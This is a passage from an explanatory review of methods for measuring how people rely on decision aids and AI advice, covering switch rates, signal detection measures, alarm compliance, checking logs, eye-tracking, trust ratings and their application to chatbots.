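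Published scores for the ECG study also vary. Campagner and colleagues report 0.52, while *Calibrating Reliance*, by Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, uses the same formula and reports 0.17. The researchers do not seem to have collected confidence ratings, so the difference probably comes from how they counted cases in which the clinician and the AI agreed.

Cabitza and colleagues pooled largely the same data and found that clinicians switched to the AI's answer in 28% of disagreements and kept their own in 72%. The switch rate ranged from 13% for MRI scans to 44% for spinal X-rays. They conclude that disuse was a bigger problem than misuse. In the MRI study, the radiologists rejected far more correct advice than they used, but they also hardly ever gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. One would expect both results from people who seldom change their minds for any reason.

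### Radiographers and dermatologists

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers with an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 sets of arm and hand X-rays. Each participant received three sets at random and decided whether they showed an abnormality. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI and, later, its yes-or-no diagnosis with a confidence percentage.

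After the diagnosis, students reported changing their minds in 32.7% of their responses and qualified radiographers in 19.3%. These percentages include responses where the AI agreed with the participant, so they are not switch rates, which count only disagreements. Measured this way, the doctor with 200 X-rays would score 25%, though she switched in 66% of disagreements.

The accuracy of the first answers suggests that both groups disagreed with the AI a little under 60% of the time, so students did not change their answers more often simply because they disagreed more often. If participants changed their minds only when they disagreed, students switched in around 57% of those cases and radiographers in around 33%.

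| Share of answers that were right | AI right: before advice | AI right: after advice | AI wrong: before advice | AI wrong: after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 44.3% | 57.3% | 59.0% | 49.4% |
| Qualified radiographers | 50.5% | 65.2% | 68.6% | 64.3% |

Right advice helped both groups by a similar amount, but wrong advice appeared to hurt students about twice as much as the other group. If so, the students' extra switching harmed them without any extra benefit. However, the differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant. The figures are also net changes, so a 9.6-point fall could mean that about 10% of answers got worse, or that about 20% got worse and 10% got better.

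The comparison between first and final answers is also imprecise. Participants gave their first answers about single images but their final answers about whole sets of two or more images, so some may have changed their minds because they had seen another view of the same arm. Participants were right only about half the time before any advice, perhaps because over 40% of them did the test on a phone.

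Dermatologists were much less likely to change their decisions after advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 223 dermatologists classified skin lesions with AI support. Their relative AI reliance averaged 10% and their relative self-reliance 86%. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less, and those more inclined to trust technology relied on it more.

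The dermatologists were probably not good at spotting wrong advice, despite the 86% rate, since people can achieve high self-reliance by ignoring the aid. They gave up right answers for wrong advice about 14% of the time and gave up wrong answers for right advice only about 10% of the time. If they had been able to recognise good advice, the second figure should have been higher. However, the lesions they first got wrong may have been unusually hard to judge, which would have made right advice harder to recognise.

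### Whether a first answer changes the second

At work, people often see an aid's output before they have decided anything, whereas a two-stage study measures how they revise an answer they have already given. Schoeffer and colleagues studied one-stage decisions for this reason, and because people may anchor on their first answer and adjust it too little. Either anchoring or justified confidence in their own diagnoses could explain why so few radiologists and dermatologists switched. To separate these explanations, researchers need to compare people who answer first with people who see the advice from the start.

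Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison in *Who Goes First?*, a 2022 experiment in which 19 veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities in animals' X-rays. Radiologists who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. With so few participants, the size of the effect on agreement is uncertain, but its direction is consistent with anchoring.

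Answering before seeing the advice may make people follow an aid less without helping them tell good advice from bad, as the reanalysis by Guo and colleagues also suggests.

Some designers ask people for a first answer in order to reduce overreliance. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing an aid so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods that improved reliance in the experiments they reviewed. But if asking for a first answer reduces overreliance, researchers who use it to measure overreliance are also changing what they measure. Their results will probably underestimate overreliance in workplaces where the advice comes first, though they may be accurate for a hospital that makes its radiologists record a diagnosis before the software shows its own.

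Researchers can avoid the problem by randomly assigning people either to see the advice from the start or to do the same cases with no aid. Suppose many doctors like the one in the example read the 40 X-rays on which the aid is wrong. Without the aid, they would get 30% wrong. If doctors who saw the advice from the start got 65% wrong, the advice would have raised the error rate by 35 percentage points. The two-stage design found the same 35% by counting harmful switches, but it required doctors to give a first answer.

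The 50% figure can also be calculated, since 35 points is half of the 70% that unaided doctors get right. This calculation assumes that wrong advice never leads a doctor to correct a mistake. If it sometimes does, perhaps because an absurd answer makes the doctor look again, the true number of harmful switches is higher than calculated.

Adding a two-stage group to the same experiment would show how much giving a first answer matters. If the two-stage doctors matched 65% of the wrong advice and the one-stage doctors matched 80%, giving a first answer would have cut agreement with wrong advice by 15 percentage points. Only four of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used a one-stage procedure. Comparing separate groups produces only averages, so researchers can't tell which doctors changed their minds or on which X-rays, and they can't calculate a switch rate for any individual.

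## Separating the ability to spot bad advice from the readiness to reject it

Suppose a hospital warns its doctors that their diagnostic software makes mistakes, and the doctors then follow fewer of its wrong recommendations. They may have become better at recognising mistakes, or they may just be rejecting more recommendations, right or wrong. Signal detection theory, a statistical theory of decisions under uncertainty, lets researchers tell these two changes apart.

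To separate the ability to spot bad advice from the readiness to reject it, researchers need to know how people respond to right advice as well as wrong advice. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of a memory test in which someone correctly says she has seen all 25 faces before. She may have an excellent memory or may say yes to every face, and researchers can only tell which if the test also includes new faces. Similarly, an experiment in which all the advice is wrong can't distinguish people who can spot bad advice from people who reject all advice.

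### Doubt and the threshold for acting on it

The theory assumes that each recommendation raises some doubt in a person's mind. Wrong advice raises more doubt on average, but the amount varies, so some correct recommendations look dubious and some wrong ones look fine. On a graph, the doubts about correct and wrong advice form two overlapping bell curves. The person rejects a recommendation if her doubt exceeds a threshold.

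Sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two curves' peaks, measured in standard deviations. It is 0 if she can't tell wrong advice from right advice at all. The criterion, c, is the distance of her threshold from the point midway between the peaks. A positive c means she needs strong doubt before she rejects advice, and a negative c means slight doubt is enough.

Researchers can't observe doubt, but they can calculate both numbers from two rates:

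d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the share of wrong advice that a person rejects (the hit rate), and F is the share of right advice that they reject (the false-alarm rate). The function z converts a share into standard deviations, so z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1 and z(0.16) ≈ −1. Someone who rejects 84% of wrong advice and 16% of right advice therefore has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0.

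### Two groups with the same sensitivity

Suppose two groups each receive 160 right and 40 wrong recommendations on yes-or-no cases, where rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 14 of 40 (35%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Right recommendations rejected | 12 of 160 (7.5%) | 40 of 160 (25%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.05 | 1.06 |
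| Criterion (c) | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| Final answers that are right | 162 of 200 (81%) | 146 of 200 (73%) |

For Group A, z(0.35) is −0.385 and z(0.075) is −1.440. Its d′ is therefore −0.385 + 1.440 ≈ 1.05, and its c is (0.385 + 1.440) / 2 ≈ 0.91.

Group B is no better than Group A at spotting errors. It rejected 12 more wrong recommendations but also 28 more right ones, and its accuracy was below the 80% it would have reached by accepting everything. If Group B had received a warning and Group A had not, researchers who looked only at wrong advice would still report that the warning cut overreliance from 65% to 35%.

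The warning could still be worthwhile, because Group B does better overall if following a wrong recommendation does more than about 2.3 times (28 / 12) as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is plausible if the first error means a missed tumour and the second means an unnecessary scan. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that the best criterion depends on the value of each kind of right and wrong response.

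When both kinds of mistake cost the same, the best criterion is

c* = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where p is the share of advice that is wrong. This follows from a formula in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*. With p = 0.2 and d′ = 1.06, c* is about 1.31. A group with this criterion would reject only 22% of wrong advice and 3% of right advice, and would get 82% of cases right. Group A is already close to that limit, so changing its readiness to reject advice would barely improve its accuracy. Suppose training instead taught Group A to reject 65% of wrong advice while still rejecting only 7.5% of right advice. Its d′ would rise to 1.82 and its accuracy to 87%.

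d′ also reflects how well people can do the task alone, so a high d′ doesn't prove that they are good at judging advice. The doctor who read 200 X-rays before and after seeing an aid's answers rejected advice at the same rates as Group A. But her first answers already conflicted with 70% of the wrong advice and 30% of the right advice, which gives the same d′ of 1.05. Seeing the advice made her less ready to disagree with it, but no better at telling when it was wrong.

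### What interventions change

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) argues that human oversight works only if people reliably detect errors, and proposes using signal detection theory to study what affects detection. The paper counts unfair outputs as errors too, so researchers must first choose a standard of fairness. Suppose an overseer objects to a shortlist of job applicants because it contains few women. She has caught an error if fairness requires equal numbers of men and women, but she may have raised a false alarm if it requires only that equally qualified applicants have equal chances.

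*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When advice contradicted people's own judgement, they rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong, but also 66% of the time if it was right. These averages correspond to a d′ of only about 0.43 and a c of about −0.63, so people rejected contrary advice readily but were poor at telling when they should. Explaining the advice did not clearly improve sensitivity overall.

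An intervention can also change the criterion without changing accuracy. In Benk and Miller's *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had no help, some received recommendations from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Here the signal was the presence of the theme, so c measured how much evidence people needed to report it.

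Recommendations lowered the criterion, c, by 0.19 to 0.34, depending on how the system presented them, while exploring the evidence did not change it significantly. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed that recommendations made people more willing to say yes. If the task were identifying criminal suspects, that change would mean more false accusations. People who knew more about such puzzles had a higher d′, but their knowledge did not predict their criterion.

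### Alarms and silence

An alarm gives advice both when it sounds and when it stays silent. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is not acting while it is silent. This meaning of reliance is narrower than using an aid's output in general, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for it. Too much compliance leads to commission errors, and too much reliance on silence leads to omission errors.

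In theory, these responses should be independent. How readily a nurse responds to a heart monitor's alarm should depend on how many of its alarms are genuine, and whether she leaves the patient alone while it is silent should depend on how often silence means the patient is well. False alarms should therefore reduce only her compliance with alarms, and missed emergencies only her reliance on silence.

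Dixon and Wickens tested this with pilots who flew a simulated drone while an alarm monitored its systems. Misses only made pilots rely less on the alarm's silence, while false alerts also seemed to make them respond less when it sounded, though the statistical evidence for the effects of false alerts was weak. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues followed up with an eye-tracking study, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, which compared alarms prone to false alerts with alarms prone to misses. Frequent false alerts made pilots look more at the gauges the alarm was supposed to monitor.

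*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports a stronger test with many more alarm errors. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a target while watching a hard-to-read gauge, which showed a failure in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third had an alarm that caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The fourth had an alarm that never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Students knew which kind of error to expect.

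Students with the false-alarm-prone system took 1.69 seconds on average to respond to a genuine alarm. Those with the miss-prone system took 0.37 seconds, about the same as those with the perfect system, so misses did not reduce compliance. But students with the false-alarm-prone system also tracked the target worse than the perfect-alarm group before any alarm had sounded. The researchers concluded that these students were checking the gauge even though their alarm never missed a failure, and that false alarms had therefore also reduced their reliance on the alarm's silence.

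A student who looked at the gauge early may instead have been preparing to check an alarm she expected, since this alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials. Dixon and colleagues thought this explanation didn't fit well with the students' slow responses, but their experiment can't rule it out.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, avoided this problem by giving a cue in every aided trial. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image, a red cue indicated that it contained a 3 or a green cue indicated that it didn't. The researchers also measured each student's criterion for reporting a 3 without any cues. This gave them a baseline for both responses:

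compliance = c without cues − c after a red cue

reliance on silence = c after a green cue − c without cues

Reliance and compliance are both 0 if a student ignores the cues. Students relied on the green cues when 95% of red cues were right, but showed no reliance on them when only 75% of red cues were right, although 90% of green cues were right in both conditions. The accuracy of green cues made no significant difference to compliance with the red cues, but with about 15 students per group, the researchers could have missed a modest effect.

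Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that false alarms do harm because people may fear missing a threat more than raising a false alarm, so any loss of trust makes them check more when there is no alarm. The explanation that people notice false alarms more than misses is less convincing here, because students saw a cue in every aided trial and learned afterwards whether their answer was right. If Wiczorek and colleagues are right, then after a hospital reduces its monitors' false alarms, nurses might check patients less often when the monitors are silent. The hospital would need to measure omission errors as well as responses to alarms.

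### How well people combine their judgement with an aid's

Researchers can also use sensitivity to calculate how well a person and an aid could do together. If their errors are independent, the best possible combined sensitivity is

d′ together = √(d′ person² + d′ aid²)

If their errors are independent, a person with a d′ of 2 and an aid with a d′ of 3 can reach a combined d′ of at most √13 ≈ 3.6. To reach it, the person would have to know how strong the aid's evidence was in each case and give more weight to the more sensitive of the two.

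*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared people with this ideal and six other strategies. Across three experiments, just over 100 participants judged whether images of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. Their aid was right 93% of the time, and the researchers told them so. Participants got about 84% of images right alone and about 90% with the aid, so they would have done better by copying it every time.

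| Strategy | d′ predicted by the strategy minus participants' actual d′ |
|---|---|
| Average the person's and the aid's evidence, with the best weights | 1.00 |
| Average the evidence with equal weights | 0.92 |
| Shift one's criterion by the ideal amount after each answer from the aid | 0.69 |
| Answer "orange" if either the person or the aid would | 0.46 |
| Always follow whichever is more sensitive | 0.29 |
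| Follow the aid in 93% of disagreements, chosen at random | 0.11 |
| Toss a coin to settle each disagreement | −0.27 |

Participants clearly outperformed only people who settled disagreements by tossing a coin. They moved their criterion toward the aid's answer, but only about half as far as they should have. In two of the experiments, the aid also displayed a number for the strength of its evidence, but participants seem to have ignored it.

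Later work, including *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024), found similar inefficiency in other tasks. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, found that performance fell furthest below the best possible level when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when people had the most to gain from following the aid.

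These people relied on their aids too little, whereas many pilots and students in simulators missed failures because they relied on theirs too much. The tasks may explain the difference. Someone with only one image to judge saves little effort by accepting the aid's answer, but a pilot can use the time saved for other tasks.

Berger and colleagues propose a procedure in which a person and an AI system decide separately and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree, so nobody has to judge advice. Using existing data, the researchers calculated that this would be 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average than showing people the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person sided against it only 47% of the time, whereas people who saw wrong advice directly rejected 80% of it. The procedure would accept more of these errors but gain more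 from the AI's right answers, which were much more common. It would need a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

### Assumptions and small samples

The formulas for d′ and c assume that doubts about right and wrong advice follow normal distributions with the same spread. If doubts about wrong advice vary more, d′ can change when a person moves her threshold, even if her ability stays the same. Groups A and B might then differ in ability after all.

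Researchers can check this by asking people how confident they are in each decision, then calculating H and F at several confidence thresholds and plotting them as a curve. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong recommendation raises more doubt than a randomly chosen right one. It is 0.5 for someone who can't tell them apart and 1 for someone who always can. Wixted notes that this area is often a more robust measure than d′ because it doesn't require particular distributions.

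Combining people with different thresholds can also distort the result. Pooled together, Groups A and B would reject 50% of wrong advice and 16.25% of right advice, which gives a d′ of 0.98, lower than in either group. The same can happen within one person's results if she becomes more suspicious after catching an error.

Another difficulty is that z(0) and z(1) are infinite, so researchers can't calculate d′ for someone who rejects all the wrong advice or none of the right advice. This happens often when each person sees only a few errors. One correction replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/N and a rate of 1 with 1 − 0.5/N, where N is the number of recommendations of that kind. Another, the log-linear correction, calculates every rate as

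(number rejected + 0.5) / (N + 1)

Bartlett and McCarley used the log-linear correction, which generally biases d′ less. But with either correction, the highest possible d′ depends on the number of cases. Someone who makes no mistakes gets a d′ of about 3.2 if she sees 4 wrong and 16 right recommendations, and about 5.0 if she sees 40 and 160. Researchers therefore shouldn't compare corrected scores from experiments with very different numbers of cases.

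Estimates for individuals are imprecise even when their rates aren't extreme. If one person had produced Group A's results by judging 200 recommendations, the 95% confidence interval for her d′ would still run from about 0.6 to 1.5. Researchers can get steadier estimates from a hierarchical model, which analyses everyone together and pulls unusual individual scores towards the group average. Bartlett and McCarley used one to compare possible strategies. Even with such a model, researchers can't learn much about a person who has seen only two or three errors.

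## Recording whether people check and what they say they trust

Sensitivity and the criterion describe which advice people reject, but not what they do before deciding. Suppose two control-room operators each confirm an aid's diagnosis of a blocked valve when the real fault is a broken sensor. The first confirms it without looking at anything, while the second opens the flow reading that contradicts the aid but misjudges it. Each has made one commission error, so they get the same score on any measure based on errors. A rule that operators must open the flow reading would help only the first, because the second already does so and might instead need a clearer display or more training.

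To tell these operators apart, researchers have to record how much each one checks information independent of the aid before accepting its output. They also have to know how much checking would have been enough.

### Counting the readings people open

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found a way to do both in 2008, using the simulated life-support system that Manzey and colleagues also used. For each fault, they listed the tank levels, flow rates and other readings that a person would need to check the aid's diagnosis. They hid every reading behind a click. A reading stayed visible for ten seconds, and the software logged each click. They then compared the list with the readings that the person opened between the alarm and the repair order:

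verification score = listed readings opened / all listed readings

Someone who opens three of four listed readings scores 0.75, and someone who accepts the diagnosis without opening any scores 0. Researchers can therefore measure complacency directly instead of inferring it from missed failures, a practice Moray and Inagaki criticised.

In this first study, 5 of the 24 participants (21%) followed a wrong diagnosis, and those who did had tended to check less. In a companion study, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 17 of 23 engineering students (74%) followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, which came after 11 correct ones. One possible reason for the difference is that some participants in the first study, but none in the companion study, had seen wrong diagnoses during training.

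In the companion study, students' checking habits also predicted who would catch an error. Over the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, students who later caught the wrong diagnosis opened an average of 89% of the relevant readings, while those who later followed it opened 49%. Only six students caught the error, so these averages are imprecise, but the difference is large. If the difference holds up elsewhere, an employer could identify people at risk of missing errors from their everyday checking, without planting any errors.

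Scores depend heavily on which readings are on the list. Manzey and colleagues distinguished necessary readings, the minimum needed to tell whether a diagnosis is right, from relevant readings, which also include merely useful ones. If a fault has five relevant readings and three of them are necessary, someone who opens only the necessary ones will score 60% on the list of relevant readings and 100% on the list of necessary readings.

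In the first experiment, students opened fewer of the relevant readings as they gained experience with the aid, but they kept opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. This counts as growing complacency if students should open every relevant reading, but as learning to check efficiently if they only need to open the necessary ones. The necessary readings are the better standard for complacency, because a person who has opened all of them already has enough information to catch the error.

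Students also checked less thoroughly when checking took more effort. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when a diagnosis took two readings to verify, 93.1% when it took three or four, and 91.1% for the hardest faults, where they had to adjust the system and see how it responded. Most of the omissions on the hardest faults came from students whose aid also carried out the repair. These students usually opened the readings but skipped the adjustments. This difference between the aids would not have appeared in an experiment with only easy checks.

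### Checking while the aid is silent

The verification score covers only the period after an alarm, so it doesn't measure whether people watch the system while the aid reports nothing. To measure this, Bahner and colleagues counted how many readings students opened per minute in the two minutes before each fault. During training, about half of the students had encountered two faults that the aid failed to announce. These students opened 19.1 readings per minute, compared with 14.4 for the others.

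When the aid first failed to announce a fault in the main test, 18% of the students with this training missed the fault, compared with 80% of those without it. The training made no difference to how thoroughly students checked diagnoses or how often they followed the wrong one. A person can therefore watch for faults the aid doesn't announce without checking its diagnoses carefully, and a single checking score for the whole aid would hide this difference. Similarly, false alarms and misses can affect compliance and reliance on silence differently.

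The count of readings per minute is a weaker measure than the verification score because the researchers had no standard for how many readings would have been enough. The count also didn't differ significantly between students who caught the first unannounced fault and those who missed it. If people are watching several readings that could each go wrong at any time, when they look may matter more than how often.

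### Looking without noticing

Many people who opened all the necessary readings still missed the error, so failing to check can't be the only reason people follow wrong advice.

| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Of those, had opened every reading needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 17 of 23 | About a fifth |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 of 42 | 11 of 18 |
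| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 11 of 88 | 5 of 11 |

To find out why, Manzey and colleagues looked at how long students in the first experiment spent on each reading they opened. While the aid was right, students who would later follow its wrong diagnosis spent about as long per reading as those who would catch it. When the aid gave the wrong diagnosis, students who caught it spent much longer on each reading than before, while those who followed it spent about the same time as usual, even though both groups opened about as many of the necessary readings.

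The researchers suggested that these students had looked at the contradictory readings without taking them in. That is plausible, but the times alone don't establish it. Noticing a contradiction gives a student a reason to keep looking, so students may have slowed down because they noticed the error, rather than noticing it because they slowed down. A student who saw the contradiction but quickly dismissed it could also have kept to the usual pace.

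In the second experiment, the researchers therefore stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis. They asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened and how those readings related to one another. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report of the same experiment, used the answers to separate three explanations for following wrong advice:

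- The student did not open all the necessary readings. This applied to six of the 11 who followed the diagnosis.
- The student opened them all but could not correctly report what they had shown. This applied to four.
- The student opened them all, reported them correctly and followed the aid anyway. This applied to one, who could not give a clear reason.

Three of the four students in the second group said the nitrogen flow had been normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it had been much lower. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

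These answers fit the idea that people can look without noticing, but they come from very few students, and faulty memory could have produced the same pattern. A student who has just accepted a diagnosis may assume that the readings agreed with it, much as some airline pilots remembered signs of an engine fire that were never there. Students who rejected the diagnosis had found a contradiction, which is easier to remember than a routine check. Asking students right away reduces this problem but can't remove it.

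### Following people's eyes

Researchers can't hide information behind clicks in every task. An air traffic controller needs to see the whole radar picture at once, so researchers have to record where she looks. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman tested experienced controllers in a simulated future system in which pilots and controllers share decisions. An aid warned the controllers when two aircraft were on course to come too close.

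Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review reports that controllers were more likely to miss such a conflict when the aid failed to warn of it than when they worked without the aid. Those who missed it had looked at the radar display less often than they did when unaided. Comparing people's gaze with and without an aid shows how the aid changes where they look, but not how often they should have looked.

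People can look at the right display and still miss what it shows. In 1997, Duley and colleagues superimposed the display that people had to monitor on the one they were already watching for another task, but they still missed many of the automation's failures. Manzey and colleagues cite a similar finding from a 2007 simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens. Some pilots looked at the indicator that showed which mode their flight automation was in, and then acted as if it were in a different mode.

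Eye-tracking can also make people seem less attentive than they are. A person may notice a gauge's needle moving at the edge of her vision, but an eye tracker would record no look at the gauge. Requiring a click to reveal each reading avoids this, but clicking is slower than glancing, so people may check less than they would with an ordinary display.

Clicks are therefore most useful for identifying people who did not check. An operator who never clicked to open a reading can't have used it if it was available only that way, whereas a click shows only that she had the chance to notice the problem. The same applies to a log of the sources that a chatbot user opens. Even a missing click is weak evidence of overreliance if the person could already have known the answer, as a pharmacist might know that a medicine is safe without looking it up.

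The log also has to record which information people opened. For some patients in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, the researchers interrupted students while they were viewing the built-in drug reference. When the alerts were wrong, 116 of the 120 students triggered this interruption, so they must have opened some drug information. Yet about 59% of those 116 still withheld the safe medicine, and 79% missed the dangerous one. A researcher who recorded only whether students used the reference would have concluded that almost everyone checked, without knowing whether they had looked up those two medicines.

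The time people take is harder to interpret than clicks or gaze. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students whose aid also carried out repairs accepted its diagnoses faster than students whose aid only gave a diagnosis. They skipped some of the harder checks, but on easier faults they opened as many of the necessary readings as the other group. Someone who accepts advice quickly may simply have checked it quickly, and someone who takes longer may be confused or busy with something else. Time is most informative when researchers compare the same person's pace on right and wrong advice and also know what she opened.

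### Asking people how much they trust the aid

A questionnaire is much cheaper than an eye tracker, and researchers can use it when they have no log of what people checked. One of the best known is the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published in 1993. It asks people about their attitudes to everyday automated devices, such as cash machines, to identify those likely to become complacent.

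Parasuraman and Manzey's review reports a correlation of −.42 between people's scores on this scale and how well they monitored automation, but only under certain conditions. Even then, the scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in monitoring (0.42² ≈ 0.18). The scale could be useful for comparing large groups, but an airline shouldn't use it to decide which pilots to supervise more closely.

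The evidence that people monitor an aid less when they report more trust in it is mixed, although one might expect questions about a particular aid's diagnoses to work better than questions about general attitudes to cash machines. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues measured trust and monitoring over time. They asked students to rate their trust in the aid from 1 to 10, and hid the question among 17 others so that students wouldn't guess its purpose.

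Two of the groups worked through 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one. In the group that had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start, trust fell sharply, then recovered over the following blocks to roughly its level before the failure. But these students checked more than the others throughout, opening 97.4% of the necessary readings compared with 92.0%. Someone who had only the later trust ratings might have concluded that the early failure no longer had an effect.

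In the group that had not seen a failure, trust rose over the first three blocks, but checking did not decline significantly. One reason may be that both groups were already checking nearly everything, so trust could have little effect on how much they checked. The link between trust and checking might be stronger in a task where checking takes more effort and people skip more of it.

The wording of a trust question also matters when an aid does more than one job. The students whom Bahner and colleagues trained with unannounced faults became more watchful while the aid was silent but no more careful about its diagnoses. A single question about trust in "the system" would not show that difference. Muir and Moray had earlier found that distrust of one function spreads to others. Researchers can't assume either pattern, so they should ask about each function separately.

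### Lower trust in advice that people accept

In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians each read 21 invented cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Ten recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. For each case, participants accepted or rejected the recommendation, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it. They then learned whether the recommendation had been correct, and gained or lost ten points.

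The average of the three ratings was 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for correct ones, after adjusting for difficulty and other factors. Yet participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748), and they rejected 16.5% of the correct ones. The researchers conclude that people may trust wrong advice less and still accept it.

That conclusion is right, but the results are less paradoxical than they seem. For a typical nurse with up to ten years' experience and an easier case, the average rating in the researchers' model is about 4.8 for a correct recommendation and 4.0 for a wrong one. Since 4 is the middle of the scale, it isn't surprising that participants accepted about half of the wrong recommendations.

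Participants' decisions may even have separated right from wrong advice better than their ratings did. They rejected 50% of wrong advice and 16.5% of right advice, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.0. Their ratings of right and wrong advice differed by about 0.4 standard deviations. The comparison is rough, because the ratings figure is adjusted for difficulty and the d′ is not. But it gives no reason to think that participants recognised errors when rating the advice and then ignored them when deciding. To test that, researchers would have to check whether individual participants gave low ratings to the wrong recommendations they accepted.

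The pilot provides limited evidence about overreliance. It had no unaided condition, and the researchers did not intend to test whether participants could diagnose the patients themselves. Nurses who accepted a wrong diagnosis may have had no way to recognise the mistake. The researchers also did not randomly assign which cases came with wrong advice, so those cases may have differed from the rest in other ways.

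Fifty decisions were missing because half of the participants had only 45 seconds per case. Choudhury and colleagues counted these as rejections, assuming that someone who trusted the advice would have accepted it in time. Leaving them out raises the acceptance rate for wrong advice only slightly, to 51.7%, but lowers the rejection rate for correct advice from 16.5% to 13.2%. The rates that exclude missing decisions better describe what participants chose, because someone who runs out of time hasn't necessarily rejected the advice.

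In the pilot, participants who said at the start that they wanted to use AI in their work also gave higher ratings to individual recommendations. Their general trust in AI, measured with a similar set of three questions, had no clear relationship with those ratings after adjustment for other factors. The pilot had only 68 participants, so it could have missed a modest relationship. Still, it would be unwise to use a general trust score from the start of a study in place of ratings of individual recommendations.

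### When self-reports are worth collecting

Self-reports are most useful for learning what behaviour can't reveal, such as what people believe about the aid. An operator may skip a check because she underestimates how often the aid errs, or she may know the true rate and skip it anyway. A log of clicks would look the same in both cases. Researchers can tell these cases apart by asking people to estimate how often the aid is wrong. An estimate is also easier to compare with the aid's actual error rate than a trust rating is.

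Another use is to find out what people noticed. Manzey and colleagues could tell that the students' answers about nitrogen flow were wrong only because they could compare each answer with a log of what the student had opened and what the reading had shown. The researchers also had to end the simulation to ask these questions, so they could ask them only once per person.

Trust ratings can also help explain why people don't use an aid at all. If clinicians leave a program switched off, researchers have no aided decisions to analyse, but a questionnaire may show whether the clinicians distrust its advice or just find it slow.

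The order of the questions can affect the answers. Asking people how much they trust a recommendation before they decide may prompt them to think harder about it, which would make them look less reliant than they usually are. Choudhury and colleagues put the decision first for this reason. But people who have just accepted a recommendation may report more trust in it to justify their choice. All the questions were also on the same screen, so participants could revise one answer to match another. Researchers could measure these effects by randomly varying the order and recording each answer before showing the next question.

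## Applying the older measures to chatbots

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether his landlord can keep his deposit. The reply contains six statements about the law, one of them wrong. He objects to one, the chatbot changes its answer, and he asks three more questions. Then he writes to the landlord, using some of what he read. He never recorded his own opinion before opening the chatbot or pressed a button to accept its advice.

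Most of the established measures come from research on aids that give one recommendation per case, and they make assumptions that this conversation breaks.

| Measure | What it assumes | Does this hold in a conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | The aid gives one recommendation, which the final decision either matches or doesn't | Yes, if the question has one answer and the chatbot doesn't change its mind |
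| Switch rate and harmful switches | The person makes a separate decision before seeing any advice | Only if researchers ask for one before the chat opens |
| Weight of advice | The first estimate, the advice and the final estimate are all numbers | Only for numerical questions with a recorded first estimate |
| Extra errors compared with an unaided group | Researchers know the right answer | Yes for checkable questions, while written work needs a scoring guide |
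| Omission errors | The aid's silence amounts to an all-clear | Rarely, because a reply depends on what the person asked |
| Sensitivity and criterion | Each piece of advice is right or wrong, and the person accepts or rejects it | Yes for short answers, while researchers have to split longer replies into statements |
| Verification score | Researchers can list the information that a person needs to check the advice | Only if they control which sources people can use |
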